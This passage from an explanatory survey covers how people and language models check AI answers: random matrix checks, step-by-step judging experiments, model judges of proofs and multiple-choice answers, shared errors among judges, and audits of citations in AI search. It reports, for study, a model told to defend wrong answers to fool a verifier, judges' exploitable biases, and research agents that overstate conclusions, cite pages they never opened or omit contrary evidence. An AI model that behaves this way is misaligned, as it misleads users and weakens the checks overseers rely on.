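where e is the effort spent on the check, ξ is the person's expertise, and ℓ is how much she has to read and keep in mind. Both f and r rise with expertise, and f also rises with effort. Dividing a review into small checks lowers ℓ for each one, but it also lowers e, and the person now has to get every check right. It therefore improves the guarantee for true claims only if the total amount to keep in mind falls far enough. The formula is an assumption chosen for illustration, and nobody has fitted it to human data.

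### Five small checks or one large one

Zhang and colleagues' main example of dividing a check is matrix multiplication. A matrix is a table of numbers, and each entry in the product of two matrices combines a row of the first with a column of the second. Let A have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The top left entry of AB is 1 × 5 + 2 × 7 = 19, and the whole product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). Suppose a model instead gives C, with rows (19, 22) and (43, 52).

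Rusins Freivalds described a way to test C in 1977 without computing AB. The checker picks a list t of random zeros and ones, multiplies B by t, multiplies A by the result, and compares this with C multiplied by t. With two columns, there are four possible lists:

| t | A(Bt) | Ct | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | Pass |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | Pass |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 52) | Fail |
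| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 95) | Fail |

The mistake is in the second column, so the check finds it whenever the second number in t is 1. If C has several mistakes, they can cancel out, but for at most half of the possible lists. This is because changing the number in t for a column with a mistake from 0 to 1, while keeping the rest of t fixed, changes the difference between A(Bt) and Ct. The difference therefore can't be zero for both values. So q is at most 1/2 for matrices of any size, provided that the model has to commit to C before the checker picks t.

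Zhang and colleagues compare five of these checks with one full multiplication of 20-by-20 matrices, giving both methods the same total effort and the same tool for exact arithmetic. Their targets are to accept at most 5 percent of wrong products and at least 90 percent of correct ones.

| | Five random checks | One full multiplication |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed chance of carrying out each check correctly | About 99% | 93.8% |
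| False acceptance, at most | 3.3% | 6.2% |
| Acceptance of a right product, at least | 91.1% | 93.8% |
| Arithmetic operations | 11,700 | 15,600 |

The five checks meet both targets, but the full multiplication misses the first. Four checks would allow 6.5 percent false acceptances, which is too many, and six would no longer guarantee 90 percent acceptance of correct products.

The full multiplication would be perfectly sound if the person never made a mistake, so the result depends on her error rate. Zhang and colleagues assumed the error rates instead of measuring them. They set the load ℓ at 0.20 for the full multiplication and between 0.010 and 0.014 for each random check. If they had used 0.10 for the full multiplication, its bound would have been 3.4 percent and it would also have met both targets.

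The bounds also treat every mistake in the full multiplication as a false acceptance. Someone who makes a mistake while multiplying will usually get a matrix that doesn't match the model's wrong answer, so she will still reject it. The real rate of false acceptance could therefore be well below 6.2 percent. The example shows that small checks can have a better guarantee, but not that people would make fewer errors with them.

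### A schedule with 100 requirements

Random checks did badly on the earlier conference schedule, where only one of the 200 requirements might be violated. Zhang and colleagues calculate how human error adds to the problem for a schedule of ten sessions. The organiser has to check that each session's speakers and room are available. She also has to check each of the 45 pairs of sessions for a clash of speakers and a clash of rooms. That makes 10 + 2 × 45 = 100 requirements.

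If the schedule breaks one requirement, a randomly chosen check misses it with probability 0.99, which is q. With c = 0.9, p is 1 − 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.991, so each passed check multiplies the evidence by only about 1.009. To reach 20, the organiser needs

log 20 / (−log 0.991) ≈ 331.4,

which means 332 passed checks. Human error is not the main reason for this, since someone who never made a mistake would still need 299. If the organiser stops after 20 checks, she will reject every schedule, good or bad.

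She would also want to ask about anything that looks suspicious. Suppose Lee gives a keynote from 10:00 to 10:30 and sits on a panel from 10:15 to 10:45. One question about Lee would expose the conflict. But the model's answers could lead her away from Lee, so questions she chooses during the conversation have no guaranteed chance of finding a conflict. Zhang and colleagues let her ask such questions as long as each round has a fixed chance of being a random check. If that chance is one in five, she needs 1,663 passed checks, because her own questions add nothing to the guarantee.

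Even when the organiser makes mistakes, checking the whole list still works better than checking at random. With c = 0.9, one pass misses a lone conflict at most 10 percent of the time, and two passes, or 200 checks, miss it at most 1 percent. But over 100 checks, she has many chances to see a conflict that isn't there. To guarantee that she accepts at least 90 percent of good schedules after one pass, c must be at least 0.9^(1/100), or about 0.99895, which allows roughly one mistake in 950 checks. Showing her the relevant records side by side could make her more reliable, or a short program could compare the times for her.

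### What the bounds have to cover

The theorems apply only to a fixed claim that is either true or false. They don't cover matters of taste, contested judgments or claims for which the evidence is unavailable. If the model revises its answer, the person has to start a new review. The guarantee applies to each review separately, so it doesn't limit the chance that the person accepts at least one of many false versions.

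Someone also has to justify the three probabilities. For matrices and schedules, q follows from the structure of the task, but c and a depend on how people and models behave. The value of c has to hold in every round, however tired the person is and however the model answers. A dishonest model could make accurate records hard to read. An average success rate, even from a good experiment, therefore isn't enough to establish c.

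No study has measured these probabilities for people who follow the procedure, and Zhang and colleagues' simulations used a language model in place of the person. The closest human evidence comes from Lim and colleagues, who asked people to find a planted error in solutions of about four steps. Participants found the faulty step 95.5 percent of the time when the solution used ordinary step-by-step reasoning, but only 52.2 percent when it followed a general template. They also reported errors in 7.7 to 20.8 percent of correct solutions, depending on the format. Each of these figures rests on fewer than 50 judgments. If false alarms were independent, then even at the lowest false-alarm rate, someone who checked five correct solutions would report an error in at least one about a third of the time.

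Zhang and colleagues propose an experiment in which three groups get the same claims, tools and total time. One group checks each claim as a whole, another makes small checks using a fixed set of evidence, and the third makes the same small checks but asks for the evidence as needed. Comparing the first two groups would show whether dividing the work helps, and comparing the last two would show whether conversation adds any benefit.

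### Judging one step at a time

Dividing an explanation into steps can also hide its flaws. William Saunders and colleagues at the research organisation Ought (2020) tested this with arguments about film reviews. An expert read a whole review and made a claim about it that was clearly true or clearly false. The expert then supported the claim with several smaller claims, each backed by quotations, and another expert added quotations that counted against them. Each judge saw only one step of an argument, and at least four judges assessed each step. The claim passed only if all its steps seemed likely to be valid.

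The judges disagreed widely about the same steps, so the results depended on how the researchers combined the judges' ratings. Under the rule that worked best, which the researchers chose after seeing the data, 10 of 24 true claims and 1 of 25 false ones passed. Under another reasonable rule, 12 true claims and 9 false ones passed.

For eight of those nine false claims, one cause was that judges overlooked missing evidence. One of these claims was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite China's ban on the film. The supporting claims established that the film made political statements and that the reviewer was excited to see the film spread, but the reviewer was excited about its artistic treatment of history, not its politics. The judges did not notice the gap, and the expert who argued against the claim could not point it out because the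 rules allowed only quotations.

Other errors were impossible to see from a single step. One false claim described a film's characters as high-school activists, and the supporting quotations called them "kids" and "brats". The full review showed that they were older, since one was a college graduate, but no short quotation showed this. In Zhang and colleagues' terms, this is a problem with q as well as c, because a judge could assess the quotations carefully, as instructed, and still accept the false claim.

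The experiment also doesn't show that the smaller claims helped. When the judges saw only the main claim and the quotations, 9 true claims and 2 false ones passed under the best rule for that format, nearly the same result as with the smaller claims.

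## How reliable is another language model as the checker?

A language model can check an argument written in ordinary prose without anyone translating it into Lean first, and it doesn't get tired. It is also cheap. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (Grayzel, 2026), an open model graded olympiad proofs for about a sixth of a cent each.

A model's average accuracy as a checker guarantees neither soundness nor completeness. Zhang and colleagues point out that model judges tend to favour answers because of their position or length, or because the judge itself wrote them. These biases may reduce average accuracy only slightly, but a prover could exploit them. A model can therefore replace the person in their procedure only if someone can bound its chance of passing a false claim, whatever the prover does. Without such a bound, users have to rely on measured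 error rates.

### One model questions another

In *Trust but Verify*, João Sedoc, Baotong Zhang and Dean Foster tested a procedure they call Prover–Verifier Deliberation. One model answers a multiple-choice question and supports its answer with three to five subclaims that can be checked separately. A second model accepts the answer, rejects it or challenges the weakest subclaim. The first model replies to each challenge and may change its answer. If the second model reaches no verdict within 12 turns, the answer counts as rejected.

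The same three researchers later calculated how often the verifier accepted the prover's first answer unchanged. GPQA Diamond has 198 graduate-level science questions. The test included 513 questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), which cover expert knowledge in many fields.

| Questions | Prover and verifier | Wrong first answers accepted | Right first answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7 of 47 (15%) | 101 of 151 (67%) |
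| GPQA | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini | 2 of 45 (4%) | 83 of 153 (54%) |
| GPQA | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 3 of 8 | 109 of 190 (57%) |
| HLE | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 134 of 417 (32%) | 24 of 96 (25%) |
| HLE | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 110 of 298 (37%) | 158 of 215 (73%) |

On GPQA, Haiku accepted 15 percent of wrong answers. Its verdict was informative because it accepted right answers far more often. Its completeness was weaker, since it rejected a third of Sonnet's right answers. GPT-5.4-mini accepted fewer wrong answers but rejected nearly half of the right ones.

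On HLE, Haiku accepted wrong answers slightly more often than right ones, although the difference could be due to chance. Its acceptance therefore didn't help users judge whether an answer was right. *Trust but Verify* suggests that Haiku challenged claims it partly understood and accepted those it could not assess at all.

GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro still separated right answers from wrong ones on HLE, but only because their completeness was higher. Gemini's false acceptance rate was no lower than Haiku's, and 41 percent of the answers it accepted were wrong. The prover also changed in these comparisons, so they can't isolate the verifier's effect.

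Zhang and colleagues also told Sonnet to defend a wrong answer to each of the 198 GPQA questions. Haiku accepted 6.1 percent of these answers in one version of the test and 9.1 percent in another that put more emphasis on being convincing. Both rates are lower than the 15 percent for Sonnet's honest mistakes. One likely reason is that the honest mistakes were all on questions that Sonnet found hard, while the deliberate ones also covered easy questions. Neither rate is an upper limit, because Sonnet had no chance to practise against Haiku.

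### Grading full proofs

A proof is harder to judge than a multiple-choice answer because one bad step can invalidate a long, otherwise correct argument. In *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) had experts examine 888 model-written proofs from university mathematics, then asked models to judge the same proofs without a reference solution.

| Model | Flawed proofs accepted | Valid proofs rejected |
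|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest reasoning setting | 26.7% | 21.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 29.4% | 21.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51.0% | 6.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 61.3% | 4.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 62.1% | 3.6% |

Claude Opus 4.8 rarely rejected a valid proof, but it accepted most of the flawed ones. Its error rates would probably be lower on ordinary proofs, because Kong and colleagues selected proofs on which another model had reached different verdicts in repeated checks. Models released since July 2026 may do better.

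GPT-5.5 sometimes rejected flawed proofs for bad reasons. It rejected 73.3 percent of them, but its score fell to 55.1 percent when the researchers also compared its criticisms with the experts'. In 94 of 95 false rejections, it had treated something harmless, such as a conventional omission, as a serious fault.

*Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* describes two ways models miss errors. Sometimes the verifier repeats the flawed reasoning as its own and accepts it. At other times it fills in a missing part of the argument without reporting the gap. One of the paper's prompts makes use of this second tendency by instructing the model to repair the proof, then reject the original if the repair was more than trivial.

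With 12 such prompts, a small open model found 137 of 140 errors at least once, while the strictest single prompt found 108. The model could recognise more errors than it reported in any one reading. But these prompts also rejected up to 37.3 percent of correct proofs, so the researchers looked for a less strict combination of prompts and accepted a proof if at least 8 of 12 readings approved it. This raised the small models' balanced accuracy by up to 9.1 percent.

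### Grading with a reference solution

Grayzel gave the model judges a correct proof to compare with each candidate. On a sample of 200 olympiad proofs, gpt-oss-120b agreed with the human pass-or-fail decision 87.5 percent of the time. Claude Opus 4.7 agreed 85.5 percent of the time and cost a hundred times as much. The difference in agreement could be due to chance.

On the full set of 1,000 proofs, gpt-oss-120b's reported scores imply that it accepted about 18 percent of the failing proofs, compared with 61 percent of flawed proofs in Kong and colleagues' test. With the reference solution, the judge didn't have to work out what a correct argument would look like, but this may explain only part of the difference because the two tests used different proofs.

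Grayzel also combined three cheap judges. When two approvals were enough to accept a proof, the judges let through about 16 percent of failing proofs and rejected 9 percent of passing ones. When all three had to approve, they let through about 7 percent of failing proofs and rejected about 22 percent of passing ones. Even then, human graders had failed roughly one in seven of the accepted proofs.

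Awarding partial credit is harder still. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) put errors into solutions to six olympiad problems and had models grade the resulting 48 solutions from 0 to 7. They measured agreement with experts on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance level, with larger disagreements counting more heavily. Two experts' agreement with each other was 0.76. The models' agreement with experts stayed below 0.70 when the models had a reference solution and marking scheme, and reached at most 0.53 without them.

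A user with a new question has no reference solution, and if she had one, she would often not need the model's proof. The results for checking without a reference solution are therefore closer to her situation.

### Confirming a fault is easier than finding one

The trained verifier in DeepSeekMath-V2 lists a proof's faults, and a second check tests whether they are real. Shao and colleagues observed that this second task is easier than finding the faults. For the hardest problems, their system checked each proof 64 times and revised the proofs until one passed every check or the system reached a limit of 16 rounds. Experts graded the best proofs and found that the system had solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

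Suppose each check has a 5 percent chance of detecting a certain error. If the checks are independent, the error survives all 64 with probability 0.95⁶⁴, or about 4 percent. But if each check also has a 1 percent chance of wrongly faulting a valid proof, that proof would pass all 64 only 53 percent of the time. Repeated checking therefore requires something like the second check to discard false alarms.

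Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, built a system around the same idea. One component reads the whole proof and then smaller and smaller parts of it, proposing as many faults as it can. Another judges each proposed fault as imaginary, minor or fatal. The system rejects the proof if the estimated probability that any one fault is fatal reaches a chosen threshold.

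Nie and colleagues wanted to spare experts from reading flawed proofs without losing the rare valid ones, so they measured how many flawed proofs a system could remove while rejecting at most 5 percent of valid ones. On research-level problems, gpt-oss-120b removed 35.9 percent by repeated voting, 58.0 percent when it proposed and confirmed faults separately, and 62.3 percent after training in confirming faults. These are best-case figures because the researchers chose each threshold using the known answers to the test problems.

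What this saves depends on how rare good proofs are. Let p be the share of proofs that are valid, a the share of valid proofs that the checker accepts, and r the share of flawed proofs that it rejects. For every valid proof among those accepted, an expert must read on average

1 + (1 − p)(1 − r) / (p × a)

proofs. If 2 percent are valid and a is 0.95, the expert reads about 34 proofs with voting and 23 with the untrained version of the new system. Most accepted proofs are still wrong, although the checker rejects more than half of the flawed ones.

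With stronger models, the system found mistakes in all 11 OpenAI mathematics preprints that Nie and colleagues examined. Human experts confirmed the mistakes, which OpenAI's own models had missed. The preprints' main conclusions survived revision. In a separate paper on the Manin constant conjecture, a problem in number theory, the system found a mistake that human reviewers and 12 rounds of review with Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra Pro had missed.

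### When a weaker checker is enough

A verifier can be too weak to solve a problem alone but still able to use a prover's help. Hammond and Adam-Day studied this in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, where the verifier learns what to ask from labelled examples. In one experiment, it had to decide whether two graphs (sets of points joined by lines) were the same apart from how their points were arranged. A useful strategy is to pick a random point in one graph and ask the prover for the matching point in the other.

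In tests of verifiers of different sizes, the smallest failed even with help, while larger ones succeeded. Help made the most difference to verifiers that could solve the problem only after learning to question the prover.

In one experiment, GPT-4o-mini (the verifier) learned to check programs with help from GPT-4o (the prover). To measure a kind of worst case, the researchers ran each trained pair ten times on every test program and counted the programs that the verifier misjudged all ten times. Most versions of the game left fewer such programs than training the verifier alone, and questioning two provers left the fewest. This count comes closer to measuring soundness than average accuracy does, although it covers only provers from the same training.

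A checker can find many errors of logic without having the answer. *Trust but Verify* gives the example of a wrong sign in a chemistry derivation, which a small model can catch by checking how one step follows from another. On GPQA's chemistry questions, every answer that GPT-5.4-mini accepted without a change was right. But it accepted only 16 percent of the answers this way, and more than half of the rest were also right.

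Checking the logic of an explanation may not expose a false fact stated with confidence, because the steps around it may be logical. To catch it, the checker needs to know the fact or have a source to look it up in. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) gives an example in which a model judge flagged a faulty answer once it could also see three relevant passages. The problem there was missing information, so a more capable judge without the passages might have done no better.

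Weaker models are less reliable proof checkers mainly because they accept more flawed proofs, which is a failure of soundness. Kong and colleagues compared 11 models on 31 doctoral-level problems. Models that wrote better proofs tended to reject more flawed proofs (rank correlation 0.78) but accept fewer valid ones (correlation −0.49). A weak model that accepts most valid proofs may therefore just be accepting nearly every proof.

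Kong and colleagues built a more reliable checker by training a 35-billion-parameter model on expert judgments and accepting a proof only if the model approved it in all eight separate readings. On 94 proofs kept out of training, this checker accepted 15.0 percent of flawed proofs and rejected 20.6 percent of valid ones, compared with 20.0 percent and 36.8 percent for GPT-5.5. A specialised checker can apparently beat a more capable general model on the kind of proofs it was trained for.

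### Errors that prover and verifier share

Adding more model judges helps only with mistakes that they make separately. Suppose that 90 percent of wrong answers contain ordinary errors, which each judge misses 20 percent of the time, independently of the others. The remaining 10 percent rest on a misconception that every judge shares. One judge then accepts 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 = 28 percent of wrong answers. Requiring three judges to agree lowers this to 10.7 percent, but no number of judges can bring it below 10 percent, because every judge accepts all the answers based on the misconception.

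Real models share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Agreement was higher between models from the same developer or with the same underlying design, and between more accurate models. More accurate models make fewer mistakes, but a second accurate model may be less likely to detect those that remain.

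The problem is most obvious when a model checks itself. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found that self-checking brought little benefit, and that models often favour solutions that resemble their own reasoning. In *Trust but Verify*, Sonnet accepted every answer when it both answered and verified in a single response, unless the instructions required at least one challenge. With that requirement, 83.9 percent of the answers it accepted were right, compared with 70.3 percent of those it did not accept. When Haiku was the verifier under the same requirement, the rates were 89.9 and 60.9 percent, so a separate verifier's verdict was a better guide to which answers were right.

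Different kinds of judges can make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a decision model, a cheaper and faster alternative to language models for grading work against a list of criteria. The researchers could not tell whether the cause was similar training, overly literal reading or disagreement among the human raters.

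Looking for contradictions will not expose every shared error. Readers caught some of ChatGPT's wrong explanations because the explanations contradicted themselves, and a disagreement between two models can also signal an error. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) notes that a shared error leaves no contradiction if it is internally consistent. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) explains that averaging scores from several evaluators can cancel their individual errors, but not a shared response to the same misleading feature.

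Checks that work in different ways can still complement each other. *Trust but Verify* compared deliberation with asking Sonnet each GPQA question eight times and trusting only unanimous answers. Twelve unanimous answers were wrong, and deliberation did not approve 8 of them. Sonnet was right on 96.3 percent of the 107 questions where both methods approved its answer.

We need evidence from outside the models to find out how many shared errors remain. *TCSAlgBench* (2026) used three votes by GPT-5.5 to judge proofs in theoretical computer science. An author then read ten accepted proofs, which GPT-5.5 had also written, and found them all correct. That is encouraging for a model judging its own work, but even if a quarter of all accepted proofs were wrong, all ten proofs in a random sample would be correct about 6 percent of the time.

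## How can factual answers be checked when there is no proof?

Most factual questions have answers that a reader can't check by calculation, so she needs evidence from outside the answer. Anyone can check the factors of 8051 by multiplying them, but checking when Bob Marley's home in Kingston, Jamaica, became a museum requires a source such as a newspaper report.

The usual explanation for a factual answer is a set of cited sources. The Miami Herald's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* (2026), a syndicated *New York Times* article, describes a case in which someone asked Google what year a museum opened. The AI Overview, a summary that appears above the search results, gave the year as 1987 and linked to a Facebook page with no opening date, a travel blog with inexact information, and a Wikipedia page that gave both 1986 and 1987. The museum opened on 11 May 1986, as a Jamaican newspaper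 reported the next day. A reader who opened all three links would have had reason to doubt the answer but could not have corrected it with confidence.

*When fluency outpaces provenance* (2026), an article on health information, separates three questions about a citation: whether the source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is good enough for the user's purpose. Most measurements concern the second question.

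### Two measures of support

*Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) defined the two standard measures. Its term "verifiability" comes from Wikipedia, whose rules require sources to support every statement.

- **Citation recall** is the share of statements that their citations, taken together, fully support. Every statement about the outside world counts, even "The Pope is Catholic", because some readers may not know it.
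- **Citation precision** is the share of citations that support their statement. A citation counts if it supports the whole statement. It also counts if it supports only part, provided that the statement's citations together support all of it and none does so alone.

Here is an invented answer of five sentences about a bridge:

| Sentence | Citations | Contents of the sources | Supported? | Citations that count |
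|---|---|---|---|---|
| It opened in 1932. | A, B | Both give 1932 | Yes | 2 of 2 |
| It is 400 metres long and carries two railway tracks. | C, D | C gives only the length, D only the tracks | Yes | 2 of 2 |
| It closed for repairs in 1987. | A | Nothing about repairs | No | 0 of 1 |
| It reopened in 1989 with a new footpath. | E | The reopening, but no footpath | No | 0 of 1 |
| It is the oldest bridge in the county. | None | | No | |

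Citation recall is 2 out of 5, or 40 percent, and citation precision is 4 out of 6, or 67 percent. A system could raise its recall by ending every sentence with citations to all the pages it found, but this would lower its precision.

### Why support is not soundness

Suppose a reader accepts a statement only if its citations fully support it. Citation recall measures how often she accepts a statement, whether or not it is true. She accepts the first two sentences about the bridge and rejects the rest. If the bridge really is the oldest in the county, she has wrongly rejected a true statement, and the low recall reflects this failure of completeness. But if the bridge never closed in 1987, she was right to reject the third sentence, and that rejection lowers recall just as much.

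Citation precision matters more to a reader who sees a citation and assumes that it supports the sentence. When precision is low, that assumption is often wrong. This resembles a failure of soundness, but citation precision doesn't measure whether the sentence is true. If sources A and B had both copied a wrong opening year from the same guidebook, the first sentence would be false but would still raise both measures. Liu and colleagues state that verifiability is not the same as factuality.

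Thomas Germain, a BBC podcast host, showed how easily someone can exploit this gap. According to the Miami Herald article, he published a blog post about an invented hot-dog-eating championship, with himself in first place. A day later he searched for the best hot-dog-eating tech journalists, and Google listed him first and cited his victory. His post fully supports that statement. A prover who can publish sources as well as answers can make a reader who checks only for support accept any falsehood. This check is therefore not sound in the classical sense, however carefully the reader does it.

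One remedy is to judge support and truth separately. *CompareDR* (2026), a test of AI-written research reports, instructs graders to check whether the original citation supports a claim, and then whether all the available evidence does. A good source that the grader finds later can't make up for a bad citation.

### What audits have found

In early 2023, Liu and colleagues put 1,450 questions to each of four AI search engines and had trained annotators judge the answers. On average, citations fully supported 51.5 percent of sentences (citation recall), and 74.5 percent of citations supported the sentence they were attached to (citation precision). Bing Chat had the best precision, 89.5 percent, but annotators rated its answers the least useful. It often copied from its sources. When asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, it copied statements about biological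 evolution, which its citations supported but which didn't answer the question.

In a later audit of newer systems, SourceCheckup (2025), Wu and colleagues automatically checked medical answers from seven models against the sources they cited. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) reports that 50 to 90 percent of the answers were not fully supported, and that even with GPT-4o searching the web, about 30 percent of its individual statements lacked support. The share is higher for whole answers partly because a single unsupported statement means the answer is not fully supported. If each of five statements independently had a 70 percent chance of being supported, only about 17 percent of answers would be fully supported.

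In *DeepTRACE*, Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025) put 303 questions to nine AI search engines and research agents, which run many searches and write a long report. Perplexity's research agent did worst, with 97.5 percent of its relevant statements unsupported by any source it listed, compared with 12.5 percent for GPT-5's research agent. A language model judged whether the sources supported the statements, and its judgments agreed only moderately with people's (a correlation of 0.62 on 100 checks). About 15 percent of the cited pages failed to open, so some statements may have had support that the audit missed.

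*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 130 research questions. For the leading commercial models, at least 94 percent of cited links worked and at least 80 percent led to a page on the right topic. But the page supported the claim only 39 to 77 percent of the time, depending on the model. A quick look at a cited page is therefore a poor check, since the page will usually seem relevant.

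When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on searches and other tool use from 2 to 150, the share of claims supported by their citations fell from 79 to 17 percent for GPT-5.4 and from 80 to 58 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. Some claims may have failed only because the method applies a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, even if it belongs only to the last sentence.

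The absolute figures are hard to compare because the methods differ. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites one benchmark on which citation accuracy ranged from 78 to 94 percent, and another on which the best system scored 65 percent for citation quality.

*Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026) reports how AI Overviews did on 1,609 questions with known answers. The overviews were right 91 percent of the time, but only 39 percent were both right and fully supported by their sources. About two-thirds of the claims in correct overviews had support, compared with about half in incorrect ones. Support was therefore a weak sign that an overview was right, although many of these claims were side facts rather than the answer itself.

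Oumi also compared two versions of the system on the same 158 questions. After Google upgraded it from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3, wrong answers fell from 11 to 6 percent, while right answers with at least one unsupported claim rose from 37 to 56 percent of all answers. The answers had become more accurate but harder to check. Oumi sells software for building claim-checking models and used its own model as the judge. It compared claims only with the passages Google linked to, so support elsewhere on a page didn't count. Google objects that the test questions contain errors and don't resemble real searches. Errors in the answer key could affect the accuracy figures, but not the finding that a third of all claims lacked support.

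In the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists assessed more than 3,000 answers that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to questions about the news. DW, one of the 22 broadcasters that took part, reports that 31 percent of the answers had serious sourcing problems and 20 percent had major factual errors.

Citations can be wrong even when a system has found good evidence. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) examines research systems in which some agents take notes and another writes the report. In one case, the writing agent paraphrased a note but dropped its citation to a 1992 shareholder letter. In another, it replaced the World Bank document cited in the note with a different document. A reader who opened the replacement would not find the evidence that the system had found.

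### Contrary evidence

A report can also mislead even when each citation supports its sentence. In *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) studied conclusions that are stronger than the cited documents justify, which they call smoothing. In their example, a report concludes that one approach to generating images looks more promising than another. It cites a paper in which people preferred the first approach's images to those of a rival system, but omits a table in the same paper that shows the rival scoring higher on an automatic test.

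To find such cases, the researchers had one model search the cited documents for evidence supporting each conclusion and another search for evidence against it. A third model then rated the conclusion from 1 (faithful) to 5 (fundamentally misleading). The researchers consider a score of 3 or more materially misleading. On four sets of questions, 23 to 32 percent of conclusions from GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Sol scored that high, compared with 45 to 54 percent for Claude Opus 5.5 and 85 to 93 percent for Gemini Deep Research. These shares are approximate, because a human annotator who checked a sample of the conclusions rated 3 or more confirmed only 62 percent of them.

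The agents often cited pages they had not read. Luna opened 19 percent of the pages it cited, and Claude Sonnet 5 opened 2 percent. For the rest, they relied on search results, which may omit a study's qualifications. When the researchers supplied the full documents and told the models to match their claims to the evidence, the share of materially misleading conclusions fell from 29 to 12 percent for Luna and from 61 to 25 percent for Sonnet 5. Supplying the documents or giving the instruction alone had a much smaller effect.

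This method can find contrary evidence only in documents the report cites. If an agent misses the best study against its conclusion, or finds it and leaves it out, a reader who checks every citation still won't learn of it. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues found signs of such selection when they asked research agents leading questions, such as why alternative energy can't replace fossil fuels. Between 55 and 95 percent of their answers gave only one side.

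### Checking one claim at a time

A source may support only some of the claims in a sentence, so FActScore, a method that Min and colleagues introduced in 2023, checks each claim separately. As *OpenFActScore* (2025) explains, a model first splits a text into "atomic facts", each containing a single piece of information. It then checks whether a chosen source, such as an encyclopedia, supports each one. The score is the fraction of facts that the source supports.

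For example, "Bob Marley's home in Kingston became a museum in 1987" might yield three facts: that Marley had a home in Kingston, that it became a museum, and that this happened in 1987. If a reliable source gives 1986, the answer scores 2 out of 3. The method gives every fact equal weight, even though the wrong year makes the answer useless to someone who asked for the year. It also assumes that the source is consistent, but the Wikipedia page about the museum contradicted itself.

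The score also depends on how the model splits the text. If it had combined the first two facts, the same sentence would have scored 1 out of 2. According to *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (2024), splitting can also add claims that the text never made or omit some that it did. Suppose a text states that some historians date a bridge to 1931. If the model shortens this to "the bridge dates from 1931", the checker will test a stronger claim than the text makes. If the model drops a false claim, the checker cannot reject it. *Atomic Fact Decomposition Helps Attributed Question Answering* (2024) reports that such errors affect every later step. Matching the split claims to the text is difficult in a similar way to matching a Lean theorem to the conjecture it is meant to express.

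*DecMetrics* (2025) tests for omissions by estimating whether the separate facts together cover the original claim. But some claims depend on how facts combine. One report in Singha Roy and colleagues' study contained the claim that using three techniques together would keep a large model fast. The evidence showed that each technique could reduce computation in some settings, but nobody had tested all three together. A checker that assessed each technique separately could have approved all three and missed the unsupported conclusion about combining them.

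Checking individual claims still helps find errors. In Zhu and colleagues' study, notes from a stronger model, placed beside doubtful claims, helped raters judge factual answers.

### Do people open the sources?

A citation lets a reader check an answer only if she uses it. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues tested this with 308 people in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025). Each person answered hard yes-or-no and either-or questions with help from an AI system that was wrong half the time. The researchers varied whether the system's answers came with an explanation, three links to sources, both or neither.

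| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Sources alone made people accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones, while explanations alone made them accept more of both. Participants still accepted most wrong answers in every condition, partly because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong.

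Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source in four chances to do so, and only 45 opened one every time. When the AI system was wrong, participants who opened a source gave the right answer only 37.0 percent of the time, compared with 24.2 percent for those who had sources but didn't open them. Participants chose whether to click, so some of this difference may arise because more careful people were more likely to open a source.

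Contradictions within an explanation also helped people reject wrong answers. One explanation claimed that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave the populations as about 213 million and 430 million, which makes Brazil's share about half. People accepted 69.7 percent of wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3 percent when it didn't. Only three explanations contained contradictions, so other features of those questions could explain part of the gap.

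Kim and colleagues used real, relevant sources that were mostly accurate, whereas the audits found many citations that don't support their claims. Some participants wrote that simply having links made an answer more credible. Irrelevant links might therefore lead people who don't open them to accept more wrong answers, but the experiment didn't test this. People may also check more when more depends on the answer. In *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Primary Care*, an interview study of doctors in the United States and the Netherlands, one doctor said they chose Perplexity because it gives sources they can check.

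## Are there correct answers that no explanation makes checkable?

For some questions, a correct answer may have no explanation that anyone could check in a reasonable time. Complexity theory studies which questions these are. Its standard for a feasible check is that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length n, such as n² or n³. A check that takes 2ⁿ steps isn't feasible, because each symbol added to the question doubles the number of steps.

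### What one prover can show

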